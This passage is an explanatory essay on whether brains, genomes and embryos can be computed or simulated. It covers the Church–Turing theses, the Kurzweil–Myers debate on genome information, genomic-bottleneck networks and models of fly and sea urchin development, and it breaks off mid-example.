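# Whether living systems differ from computation in ways that stop software from copying or surpassing them

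## What it means to say that a living system can be computed

Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether living things work by computation, and about what follows if they do not. Some argue that genomes, embryos, cells and brains are not algorithms, and that forecasts of a human brain copied into software, or of AI systems that rapidly improve one another, rest on a mistake about biology. Others reply that a computer can simulate a living system as it can any other physical system, or that software can outdo living systems without copying them. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "computed" to make several claims, and it is possible to accept one while rejecting another.

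### Algorithms, Turing machines and computability

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that a machine can carry out without judgement. For example, a machine can add one to a number in binary, the notation that uses only 0 and 1, by starting at the rightmost digit. If the digit is 1, the machine changes it to 0, moves one step left and repeats. If it is 0 or a blank, the machine changes it to 1 and stops. A person could follow the same steps without knowing what a number is. Starting from 1011, which is eleven, the steps change the last two digits to 0 and the digit before them to 1, giving 1100, which is twelve.

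The British mathematician Alan Turing defined this kind of routine mathematically in 1936. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a tape of squares, each blank or marked with one symbol. It reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which rule comes next. The routine for adding one is a very small Turing machine. Turing also described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other Turing machine when its tape contains a description of that machine. Ordinary digital computers work on the same principle.

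A function is computable if some Turing machine gives the right answer for every input, given enough time and tape. Most functions are not computable, because there are only as many programs as there are whole numbers, and there are far more functions than that. The usual example is the function that takes a machine's number in a list of all Turing machines and returns whether that machine ever stops. No Turing machine can give the right answer for the whole list, even with unlimited time, so calling a function uncomputable is a much stronger claim than saying it would take too long to calculate.

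### A thesis about clerks and a thesis about physics

People use the name "Church–Turing thesis" for two quite different claims. The original, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward in 1936, concerns what a person can calculate by rote. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), gives the conditions for a rote method: a finite number of exact instructions, a result after finitely many steps, no equipment beyond pencil and paper, and no insight required of the person. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate in this way. In 1936 a "computer" was still a person who did calculations as a job, and Turing's machine was a model of such a person. There is little doubt about this thesis. Church and Turing defined the calculable functions in very different ways,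 but their definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions, as did several later ones.

The physical thesis came half a century later. The physicist David Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every physical system that could exist in finite form. By a perfect simulation he meant one that no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish from the real system. He presented this as an empirical claim about nature, like the conservation of energy. He also pointed out that a Turing machine cannot meet this standard in classical physics, because the possible states of a classical system form a continuum and a Turing machine accepts only a countable set of starting descriptions. He therefore proposed a quantum computer instead. Copeland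 and his fellow philosopher Oron Shagrir later kept the ordinary Turing machine and relaxed the standard from perfection to any specified accuracy. Their version is the one that matters for biology, and it holds that an ordinary computer could, in principle, simulate every physical process as closely as anyone needs.

Nobody knows whether the physical thesis is true. Quanta Magazine (2015) noted that no one had deduced even a relaxed form of Deutsch's principle from the laws of physics, partly because physicists do not yet know all the laws. Copeland also recounts a mathematical reason for doubt. In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the equation for waves in three dimensions, started from a computable state, can lead to behaviour that no Turing machine can approximate. Whether such a starting state ever occurs in nature is an open question. None of the worked-out counterexamples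 that Copeland describes is a cell or an organ, so the physical thesis seems a reasonable assumption about living tissue. But it is still an assumption about physics, and the success of the 1936 thesis does not make it more likely to be true.

Every attempt to define rote calculation has picked out the same functions, the ones a Turing machine can compute. The definitions agree only about what a person following rote rules can do, so their agreement is no evidence about what other machines, or organs, can do. Arguments about brains often go wrong here. One such mistake, which Copeland named the "equivalence fallacy", is to conclude from this agreement that no machine of any kind could do more than a Turing machine.

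The philosopher John Searle made a related mistake about the brain. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he wrote that it follows trivially from Church's thesis that a computer can simulate a brain, since a computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps. Copeland objected, in an earlier version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that nothing Church or Turing proved has this consequence, and that a completed neuroscience might need functions that no Turing machine can calculate. Searle may well be right that a computer can simulate a brain, but his argument requires the physical thesis.

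### Four claims about a heart

With the two theses apart, the debate over living systems comes down to four claims:

1. Living systems carry out computations.
2. A computer could, in principle, simulate their behaviour to any accuracy needed.
3. A computer could do so with measurements that people can obtain and computing power that they can build.
4. Software can match or exceed what living systems do without simulating them.

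Searle used the heart's pumping of blood as an example of a fact that does not depend on how anyone chooses to describe the organ. Few people would say that the heart also computes something, but a program could still simulate the electrical wave that crosses the muscle, the contraction that follows and the pressure in the chambers. Other programs simulate the weather in much the same way, and this does not imply that storms are computers.

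A living system that can be simulated in principle may still be impossible to simulate in practice. Suppose an accurate simulation of a patient's heart needed the state of every ion channel (the pores that let charged particles through a cell's membrane). Even if the physics were computable, there might be no instrument that could measure those states in a living person, or no computer that could finish the calculation within the patient's lifetime.

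Even then, a surgeon could use a mechanical pump, which has no muscle cells or ion channels and can be designed without simulating them. A simulated heart does not move blood.

The pump is hardware, but the claim about matching is about software. Software can take over a job by itself only where the product is information, and rote arithmetic was an early case. Copeland records that in 1947 Turing expected the Automatic Computing Engine, an early British electronic computer, to do the work of about 10,000 human computers, the clerks who did calculations. An electronic computer does the sums without reproducing a clerk's pauses and slips, or anything that happens in the clerk's head.

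Simulation also differs from emulation. A simulation reproduces what a system does by any internal means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the system's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote a roadmap for brain emulation in 2008. For example, a formula fitted to a year of someone's pulse readings would simulate the pulse. A model built from measurements of that person's heart muscle would be an emulation if the beat arose in the model as it does in the muscle.

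The two are likely to behave differently when conditions change. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain.

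### Is the brain a computer?

The claim that living systems compute is easy to reject for a heart but harder to reject for a brain, which works mostly with signals.

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger and four co-authors (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) reject the idea that the brain, or any organism, is a computer. They accuse people who think of the brain this way of mistaking the map for the territory. Drawing on Copeland's history, they argue that Church and Turing modeled one human activity, calculation by rote, and did not offer this as a model of the brain or of nature. A program that approximates a neuron works on symbols, but those symbols belong to the program, and on this view anyone who calls the neuron a computer is attributing a feature of the model to the cell. Jaeger and colleagues call this the equivalence fallacy and cite Copeland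 for the term, but he uses it for an inference about the limits of machines, while they use it more broadly for the belief that brains, or the world, are computers.

Their charge is a good objection to anyone who cites Church and Turing as proof that brains compute. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini made much the same complaint in *The Church-Turing Fallacy*, arguing that the thesis has no bearing on which physical systems perform computations. The charge is weaker as an argument that brains do *not* compute, because a theory devised for clerks may also fit other things. Copeland himself notes that computer scientists now study enzymatic and slime-mould algorithms.

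The point about maps does not rule out simulation either. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish simulating a process from being a computation, and they accept that algorithms can partly mimic organisms. They also argue that no algorithm can fully capture how an organism picks out what is relevant to it, an ability they trace to autopoiesis, a living system's continuous production of its own parts. If they are right, simulation has a limit too, but showing this requires a separate argument from the point about maps.

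Searle objected that computation works on symbols, and that whether a physical state counts as a symbol depends on how someone interprets it. With a liberal enough interpretation, he wrote, the wall behind his back was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it matched the structure of the program. It would then be true but worthless to say that the brain is a computer, since the wall would be one too. Searle thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but would still depend on an observer. The problem also matters in practice, because scientists testing a computational theory of something need to know what counts as a computation in a physical system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains.

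Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about neuroscience, argues in *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* that the brain runs an algorithm even though it is not a computer in the everyday sense, with separate software and hardware. He compares it to a mechanical adder, a device whose moving parts carry out binary addition. The adder runs an algorithm, even though it makes no sense to ask which part of it is the software.

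A thought experiment can test whether an organ runs an algorithm. Byrnes estimates that about 0.2% of the neurons in the human central nervous system, mostly cells of the retina, handle physical and chemical input and output. Suppose the other 99.8% were removed and the remainder connected by radio to a fast enough computer with the right program. Byrnes holds that the person would be as competent as before, so by this standard the brain runs an algorithm. The same operation would fail on a heart, spleen or lung, because a program cannot do physical work such as carrying oxygen from the air into the blood.

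This at least answers Searle's example of the wall, since interpreting a wall as running WordStar does not let anyone type a letter on it. But nobody has done the experiment, and in predicting its result Byrnes assumes that some program could reproduce what the missing neurons do. He supports that assumption by observing that brains obey the known laws of physics and by briefly citing the Church–Turing thesis. The 1936 thesis cannot support it, for the reasons Copeland gives, though the physical thesis could. His argument that the brain computes is therefore mostly an argument that a computer could simulate it, along with the correct observation that most of a brain's work is handling signals.

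One reader of the post also complained that Byrnes never properly defines an algorithm, and that a brain could pass his test while working quite unlike a computer, for instance by some quantum process that an ordinary machine could match only with 100,000 times the resources. Another pointed out that people design an adder's logic before they build it, whereas evolution started from no such design. Byrnes replied that nobody designed the human eye in advance either, and it still works by the principles of optics. His reply is fair, but applying it to the brain is partly a prediction, since he acknowledges that science does not yet know the brain's algorithm.

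Some of this dispute is about what the word "computer" means. After a reader corrected him, Byrnes added a note in February 2026 saying that computer scientists would call his "machine that runs an algorithm" a computer, and would call a laptop a programmable computer. He does think the brain is a computer in that sense, while Jaeger and colleagues, who tie computation to formal procedures on symbols, do not.

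### Which forecasts need which claim

The forecasts depend on the word less than one might expect. Whole brain emulation would simulate an entire brain from measurements of its structure and activity. The simulation would have to reproduce the internal causes of a person's behaviour, since a good imitation of the behaviour alone would not be enough. This must be possible both in principle and in practice, but it does not require the brain to be a computer already.

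Critics have sometimes assumed that a computer can simulate a system only if that system is itself a computer. In The New Atlantis, Shulman asserted that all research in AI and brain emulation starts from the premise that the mind is a computer. A physicist commenting under the post asked whether a jet engine is a Turing machine, and whether a computer can simulate the engine. Shulman answered that his question was whether the theory of computable functions can capture the mind entirely. This is a better question, and it concerns whether the mind can be simulated in principle. In practice, emulation is plainly unfinished. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once.

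Growth through machine learning, in which programs improve by adjusting themselves to data, requires only that software can match living systems without simulating them. A forecast of an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in machine intelligence because AI systems improve AI systems, can rest on such software alone. A proof that cells are not computers, or that nobody will ever map a human brain, would not weaken that forecast. An objection has to show that some of the work the software must do depends on something in organisms that no program can capture. Jaeger and colleagues make this kind of argument when they hold that algorithms cannot frame problems for themselves in an open-ended world. Whether their argument succeeds depends on what software turns out to be able to do, which cannot be settled by deciding whether brains are computers.

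## How much of a brain the genome specifies

Simulating a brain requires a description of one, and the genome seems to limit how long that description has to be. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or letters, and a fertilised egg with two copies of it grows into a person with a working brain. If everything a person inherits about the brain fits into that DNA, the brain's design may be much simpler than its many trillions of connections suggest. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made this argument at a conference in August 2010, and the biologist PZ Myers attacked it within days.

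### Kurzweil's million lines of code

The journalist Priya Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, reported Kurzweil's estimate of how much information in the genome specifies the brain. A bit is a choice between two options, so each base pair, which has four possible forms, takes two bits. The genome's three billion base pairs therefore hold six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes (750 million, to be exact). Much of the genome is repetitive, and Kurzweil said that lossless compression, which shortens a file without discarding anything, would reduce it to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of this to the brain, which makes a million lines of code at 25 bytes a line. Terry Sejnowski, who ran a computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate the brain.

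The compression step is the weakest. Fifty million bytes for three billion base pairs is about 0.13 bits per pair. *DNA-COMPACT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2013) needed 1.72 bits per pair for bacteria and 1.84 for yeast without a reference genome. Human DNA is more repetitive and should compress further, but a thirteenfold improvement seems out of reach.

A better way to arrive at a similar number is to measure how much of the genome natural selection has preserved. Selection weeds out harmful mutations, so DNA that has changed less than chance would predict is probably doing something useful. The share given in the title of *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) comes to about 60 million bytes. A later comparison of 240 mammals, used in *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, puts the share at about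 13%, or just under 100 million bytes. Kurzweil's 50 million is therefore a reasonable guess at how much of the genome matters, even though no compression program would shrink the genome to that size. Ganapati's report gives no reason for assigning half of it to the brain, but assigning all of it would only double the result.

In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, Myers disputed the premise that the design of the brain is in the genome. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote. For Myers, the program is the organism's development, in which the regulatory parts of the genome interact with the environment and cells interact with one another. Anyone starting from DNA would have to simulate all these interactions to get a brain.

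Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive a brain from DNA. He said he had brought up the genome to rebut the idea that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code, arguing that the genome limits how much information a brain contains before it interacts with its environment. He added that he had predicted success within two decades, not one. His account is believable, because in an earlier piece, Edge's *THE INTELLIGENT UNIVERSE*, he had used the same figure of 800 million bytes to argue that the brain's complexity is considerable but not vast. Ganapati also quoted him as saying that the aim was to understand how the brain operates, and not necessarily to build "a grand simulation".

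Myers argued in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* that the amount of information in a seed does not limit the complexity of what develops from it, because later activities and interactions add more information. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel chip and announces how little information it takes to create operating systems and computer games.

The usual way to make this precise is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A few lines of code can print a million digits of pi, so the digits have a short description, however irregular they look. If a process starts from a seed and follows fixed rules, the seed and rules describe everything it will produce, because running it again gives the same result. Interactions within the process cannot make this description longer, but information from outside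 can. The games on an Intel chip are information from outside, since programmers wrote them. Myers's analogy works for the brain only to the extent that a developing brain also takes in information from outside its genome.

Even if the bound is correct, the program could still be very hard to find. Twenty-five million bytes are 200 million bits, so there are 2^200,000,000 possible programs of that length. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every output. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to produce a working genome.

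### The wiring does not fit

A simple count shows why the genome cannot contain a list of the brain's connections. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 10^14 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(8.6 × 10^10), or about 36 bits, just as twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one item among a million. A list with the target of every synapse would therefore need

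10^14 × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10^15 bits, or about 450 terabytes.

This is some 600,000 times the size of the raw genome.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, published nearly the same count, using 10^11 neurons and 37 bits per synapse. He concluded that the genome is at least six orders of magnitude too small, which rounds his figures up slightly. The genome is too small even under more lenient assumptions. If each neuron could connect only to cells in a nearby group of 100,000, specifying each target would take 17 bits and the full list would still exceed 200 terabytes. *Lost in translation* assumes just one bit per synapse, which still leaves the genome about 17,000 times too small.

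The roundworm *C. elegans* is different because it has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. A list of which neuron each synapse connects to would take roughly 7,000 bytes, a tiny part of what the worm's genome of about 100 million base pairs could hold. Inbred worms have largely the same wiring, so their genome could act as something like a lookup table.

For a larger brain, the genome has to contain wiring rules instead. Zador's simplest example is a rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. This rule can produce a grid of any size, though the grid would probably not be a very interesting nervous system. Kurzweil also relied on repetition. He said that the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complex module about a billion times.

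Myers accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements but said that each pyramidal neuron, the typical large cell of the cortex, is unique. The neurologist Steven Novella, in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), added that each copy of a module has its own pattern of connections to the rest of the brain and the body. The pattern is fairly simple in the primary visual cortex, where a grid of neurons corresponds to the visual field, but nobody knew how complicated it was in the regions responsible for abstract thought.

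Myers also said that the genome does not specify the differences between pyramidal neurons. If so, a generic brain does not need any particular set of differences, since people are born with different ones and their brains work, though it probably needs some. A copy of one person's brain needs that person's actual differences, which can only be found by measuring that brain. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are at best an estimate for the generic brain, and they do not shorten the description that whole brain emulation would need.

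### What reads the genome

How short a description can be depends on what reads it. A one-page document can be a very small file because the word processor already has instructions for drawing the letters. DNA also needs something to read it, and anyone simulating development would have to supply that too.

An egg contributes more than its DNA sequence. The geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the computer scientist Nick Cheney point out in *The Genomic Code* (2024) that an egg's DNA is packaged so that only some stretches are accessible, and that proteins already in the egg are the first to read it. They add that the previous generation's genome directed the making of those proteins and that packaging. This weakens the case that the egg holds a large separate store of inherited design. Still, every genome so far has needed an existing cell to read it, and a programmer with only a DNA sequence would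 have no such cell.

Chemistry and physics also shape the brain. Proteins fold, membranes pull tight and cells stick together without any instructions in the DNA for how forces work. A program that simulates an embryo, however, has to include the laws of physics or some approximation of them. Those laws might add little to the program's length but could vastly increase its running time, which a count of bytes does not measure.

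The environment's contribution is harder to assess. Novella objected that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, depth perception needs experience with both eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language. On his view, the genome provides a process for building the brain, and that process depends on sensory input.

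But animals do many things with very little experience. Zador points to colts that walk within hours of birth and spiders that are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of a related species dig burrows like those of their biological parents, so the design cannot have come from their upbringing. Often genes and experience both matter. When young rats first explore a space outside the nest, certain cells in the hippocampus begin to respond to particular places. The tendency to form this map of places is innate, but its contents depend on where the rat goes.

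Kurzweil's bound is therefore defensible for the inherited part of the design, if it can leave out the information supplied by a cell, the laws of chemistry and normal surroundings. It does not limit the information in an adult brain, and nobody has worked out how many bytes the omitted items would add. The brain's dependence on experience is also a weaker objection to a machine that can have experience of its own. Kurzweil himself said that a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone trained it.

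### From sequence to shape to function

Myers named one early step of this reading, working out a protein's shape, as an obstacle in itself. A gene specifies a chain of amino acids, the chain folds into a protein, and the protein's shape largely determines what it can do. In 2010 nobody could reliably calculate the shape from the sequence. Myers predicted that by 2020 it would not be possible to put a single unknown protein sequence into a computer and get back a complete description of its functions.

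In late 2020, just as the deadline arrived, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory methods determine them. AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that learned from known structures and from families of related sequences, and it predicts the finished shape without simulating the physics of the chain as it folds. Software thus largely got past the folding problem, which Myers had called an essential first step toward deriving a brain from DNA.

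AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit with one another and with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Programs such as Boltz-2, from 2025, estimate how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein.

None of this describes what a protein does. Myers's example was RHEB, a protein of only 184 amino acids that helps control how cells multiply by activating one group of proteins and inhibiting another. A predicted structure could show where RHEB touches its partners, but not which cells contain those partners, in what amounts, or what the cells do as a result. Some programs do predict function, but they mostly assign standard labels to a protein by comparing it with others that laboratories have already studied.

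Myers's prediction held in 2020, and no known program has disproved it since. It was a very safe prediction, because decades of experiments have probably not fully described the functions of any human protein. He also claimed that nobody could simulate a whole brain without knowing in complete detail how RHEB works. That would be true of a simulation that started from DNA, but one built from measurements of neurons might be able to leave out most proteins, depending on how much detail is needed to reproduce behaviour.

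### Blueprint, program, recipe or model

Myers and Kurzweil were also repeating an older disagreement about what a genome is. Popular accounts often call it a blueprint. Mitchell and Cheney accept this comparison for proteins, since a gene corresponds part by part to the protein it encodes, but it fails for the body. No stretch of DNA corresponds to the left ear the way part of a house plan corresponds to the kitchen, and a house plan does not normally explain how to build the house. Genetically identical animals also turn out differently even when raised in nearly identical conditions, which would be surprising if the genome were a fully detailed plan.

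In 1961, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and, separately, the geneticists François Jacob and Jacques Monod introduced the idea of a genetic program. Mayr wanted to explain how development could move toward a goal without a mysterious force guiding it. Jacob and Monod had studied how bacteria switch genes on and off. In their best-known case, *E. coli* makes the proteins for digesting the sugar lactose only when lactose is present and glucose is absent, a rule that looks much like a line of code.

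The comparison reflects the fact that development happens in steps and that genes respond to conditions. But the activity of most genes varies by degrees and fluctuates at random instead of simply switching on or off, and the same protein does different jobs in different parts of the embryo. Mitchell and Cheney distinguish the developmental program, the observable sequence of steps, from a genetic program that supposedly lists those steps in the DNA. Myers's slogan makes a similar distinction, placing the program in development, where biologists can observe it, and not in the genome.

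Comparing the genome to a recipe gives physics a larger role. A baker combines ingredients in a certain order, and chemical reactions that the recipe doesn't describe turn them into a cake. The recipe reliably produces cakes, but no two are exactly the same. Supporters of developmental systems theory go further and treat the genome as one of several resources that an organism inherits, along with the cell, the environment and sometimes culture. They are right that a change in any of these can change the outcome. Mitchell and Cheney object that the view is too vague to use for modeling. It also makes it harder to explain why cats have kittens in such varied environments.

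Their own proposal is that the genome resembles part of a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate new examples of something, such as pictures of horses. An encoder compresses each picture into a small set of numbers, each given as a range of values. A decoder turns a random sample from those ranges into a picture, so it can produce horses that were in none of the original pictures. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the genome holds the compressed numbers, and development is the decoder.

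The comparison explains some facts that the older metaphors explain poorly. Most traits depend on many genes, and most genetic variants affect several traits, yet breeders can change one trait without changing all the others. Similarly, each number stored in an image generator can affect many features of a face, but an operator can change the face's age and leave the other features alone by adjusting the right combination of numbers.

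Mitchell and Cheney also describe where the comparison fails. An embryo has to build its own decoders as it develops, because each new type of cell reads the DNA differently. The variation comes from noise during development, not from ranges stored in the genome. They also leave open which physical elements make up the stored variables. *Trends in Genetics* published the proposal in 2025, and in Trinity College Dublin's *Unlocking nature's code* (2025) Cheney recommends it as a platform for experiments. It has not yet been used to predict how any particular organism develops. In the argument about brains, it is mainly useful for explaining how a short code could be enough when the decoder supplies much of the detail.

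### Small networks that generate larger ones

Zador's group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory has tested a version of this idea in software. Zador calls the mismatch between a small genome and a large brain the genomic bottleneck. He suggests it may be useful, because a code too small to record every detail has to keep what matters most. In *Why AI Needs a Genome* (Nautilus, 2021), an article his laboratory helped fund, he compared the genome to study guides that reduce a novel to its plot and themes.

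*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) describes two artificial neural networks. The p-network (for phenotype) performs a task, and the smaller g-network (for genome) generates the p-network's connections. Each neuron in the p-network has a binary label, loosely modeled on the molecules that real neurons carry on their surfaces. The g-network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

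Training alternates between the two. The researchers train the p-network on its task for a short while, then train the g-network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. They replace the p-network's connections with the g-network's approximation and start again. What counts is how well the p-network performs straight after the g-network has generated it, before it has any further training. Formally, they look for a genome G that makes

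J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

as small as possible, where E₀ is the error before training, H is the size of the genome and γ sets how much size matters. In practice they fixed the size and reduced the error.

| Task | Compression | Performance before further training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% correct, against 98% for a fully trained network |
| The same | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
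| Recognising objects in small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% correct, against 89% when fully trained |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | about 3,500-fold | nearly as good as a trained network |
| Running as a simulated cheetah (HalfCheetah) | 4.9-fold | close to the level that training eventually reaches |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on either recognition task. For the digits, the g-networks used 1,973 numbers to generate the p-network's 636,010. Shuffling the generated connections reduced performance to chance, so the g-networks had captured the pattern of the wiring and not just the typical strength of a connection.

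Compression sometimes improved what the network learned. Simulated cheetahs that learned without it often earned their reward by tumbling or sliding on their backs, while those with compressed networks ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. In tests with photographs, a g-network helped as much as the full set of connections did with a new task, reading house numbers. But a network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections. Compressed networks also performed better at the start but did not learn any faster from there.

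These results show that a small set of rules can produce a network that works immediately. They are weaker evidence that a genome could do the same for a human cortex. Artificial networks usually have far more connections than they need, and Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often delete 90% of them with little loss. The compression ratios are also well below the factor of 600,000 from the synapse count, though a genome has to supply only the innate wiring. The researchers argue that the minimum size of a g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, which would let it scale to very large brains. But nobody has shown that a g-network near that minimum could generate anything as capable as a cortex.

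Later versions are closer to biology in some respects. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a stochastic genomic bottleneck stores a range of possible strengths for each connection instead of a single value. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation based on canonical cell type connectivity* (2025) describes an evolutionary search by Stöckl, Lang and Maass that adjusted only how likely one type of cell was to connect to another. The resulting networks of spiking neurons could perform basic computations and control movement.

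Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, came closest to addressing the question of repeated modules. They trained one module of 20 to 80 neurons on an easy memory task, such as reporting whether the last two digits of a binary sequence contain an odd number of ones. Each time they lengthened the stretch of digits, they added an identical copy of the module, and a small g-network generated the links from one copy to the next. Training the links directly adds 6,400 weights for each new 80-neuron module. The g-network hardly grew as the task became harder, and in the smaller modules its links also withstood random disturbance better than directly trained links did.

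This supports part of what each side said in 2010. Earlier work had found that copying the links along with the modules did not work, as Novella's objection would suggest. But the g-network generated links that were very similar from one module to the next, unlike directly trained links, so the connections could be as redundant as Kurzweil supposed and still work. The tasks are tiny, however, so we can infer little about the cortex from success on them.

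All the g-networks in these experiments also start with neurons that are already identified, which an embryo lacks. Shuvaev and colleagues gave every neuron a label in advance and did not count the labels toward the size of the genome. Hamidi and colleagues gave their g-network the number of each neuron and module. In an animal, cells have to acquire their identities and reach their positions as the body forms, before rules like a g-network's could generate any wiring.

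## How embryos build bodies, and which steps have been computed

Before neurons can connect, an embryo has to produce them and get them into place. Development starts with molecules the mother leaves in the egg. Genes then switch one another on and off, cells signal to their neighbours, sheets of tissue bend and fold, and neurons grow toward their targets. These steps overlap, but researchers have mostly modeled them one at a time. Models have predicted some of the early steps very accurately, but none yet simulates the whole process from egg to animal.

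### Molecules laid down in the egg

A fruit fly's egg already has a front and a back. The mother supplies the materials for three signals: Bicoid, which is most concentrated toward the head end; Nanos, which acts toward the tail; and Torso-like, which acts at the two tips. Everything the embryo later does along that axis depends on them. Petkova, Tkačik and colleagues (2019) found in *Optimal Decoding of Cellular Identities in a Genetic Network* that gene activity carried no information about position in embryos with none of the three signals.

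A sea urchin's egg is lopsided too. *β*-catenin, a protein from the mother, enters the cell nuclei at the vegetal pole, one end of the embryo. According to *From Genes to Gonads*, a review of sea urchin reproduction, this starts the cascade that produces the gut, muscle and skeleton. The models described below start with these maternal molecules already in place and do not explain how the mother's body put them there.

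### Reading a position from four genes

About two hours after fertilisation, a fly embryo is a single large cell with thousands of nuclei near its surface. Four genes called gap genes (*hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *giant* and *knirps*) respond to the maternal signals and to one another. Each is active in one or more broad bands across the embryo. Their proteins then control the pair-rule genes, which become active in narrow stripes that indicate where the body's segments will form.

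Petkova and colleagues wanted to know how precisely the four protein levels identify a nucleus's position. They measured all four at once in 38 normal embryos and recorded the average levels at each position, along with how the levels varied. Bayes' rule turns these measurements around, so that the levels give the position:

P(x | g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄) ∝ P(g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄ | x)

Here x is the position and the g's are the four levels. The level of *Krüppel*, for example, peaks near the middle of the embryo, so a nucleus with half the maximum level could be on either side of the peak. A second gene that is active on only one side removes the ambiguity. With all four genes, the calculation locates a nucleus to within about 1% of the embryo's length, which is less than the distance to the next nucleus.

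This shows that the information is there, but the embryo might not use it. To test whether it does, Petkova and colleagues measured the distorted gap gene levels in six kinds of mutant that lacked one or two of the maternal signals. They then used the calculation from normal embryos to predict where the pair-rule stripes would appear. In embryos without Bicoid, nuclei 55% of the way along had levels normally found at 67%, where the sixth stripe of the gene *eve* forms, and the stripe did appear at 55%. Levels typical of the seventh stripe occurred at both 23% and 70%, and the mutants had a stripe at each.

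For nearly all of the 70 stripes with an identifiable position, the predicted position was correct to within the natural variation between embryos. The researchers had not adjusted any parameters to fit the mutants. They failed to predict three stripes, predicted three that did not appear, and analysed 11 blurred stripes separately. The predictions failed when the researchers treated each gap gene as either on or off, so the exact levels matter.

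This calculation starts from measurements of the gap proteins, so it covers only one step of development. It also leaves out the molecular machinery that responds to those proteins. In the terms used earlier, it simulates that step but does not emulate it.

Sokolowski, Gregor and colleagues (2023), in *Deriving a genetic regulatory network from an optimization principle*, modeled the step before it, in which the maternal signals produce the gap gene pattern. Their embryo is a row of 70 nuclei. In each one, the level of each gap protein changes according to

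rate of change = production − breakdown + diffusion from neighbours + noise.

More than 50 parameters determine how strongly each gene responds to the others and to the maternal signals. Sokolowski and colleagues searched for the values that made the protein levels carry the most information about position, given how many molecules a nucleus can produce, rather than fitting the values to the measured pattern as is usual. Their best network carried about 4.2 bits, enough to sort nuclei into 18 zones without error, compared with about 4.3 bits in real embryos.

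The resulting pattern looks much like a real fly's. It has errors, such as in the hindmost band of *hunchback*, and fitting the model directly to the data didn't remove them, so the model is probably still too simple. The researchers also steered the search toward the real pattern at first, then removed the bias to check that they had found a true optimum. There may be several such optima, and related species may use different ones. Even so, a general principle and some measured limits were nearly enough to recover a network that biologists had spent decades working out.

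### A sea urchin in ones and zeros

Treating each gene as either on or off was enough to model part of sea urchin development. *Developmental gene regulatory networks in sea urchins* (Martik, Lyons and McClay, 2016) describes how Eric Davidson's laboratory at Caltech led the effort to map the urchin's gene regulatory network, the set of genes and proteins that switch one another on and off in a cell. Researchers disrupted genes and signals and recorded which other genes changed. In *Predictive computation of genomic logic processing functions in embryonic development* (2012), Peter, Faure and Davidson turned part of this map into a Boolean model, which represents on as 1 and off as 0. The model covers the first 30 hours of development in four regions of the embryo and includes about 50 genes that direct cells toward becoming gut, skeleton, muscle or immune cells.

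A small, simplified piece of the network shows how such a model works. The protein Pmar1 represses the gene for HesC, and HesC represses the gene for Delta. Delta sits on the surface of a cell and activates a receptor called Notch on the cells next to it, which helps to switch on the gene *gcm* there. This gives three rules:

- HesC is on at the next step if Pmar1 is off now.
- Delta is on at the next step if HesC is off now.
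- *gcm* is on in the neighbouring cell at the next step if Delta is on now.

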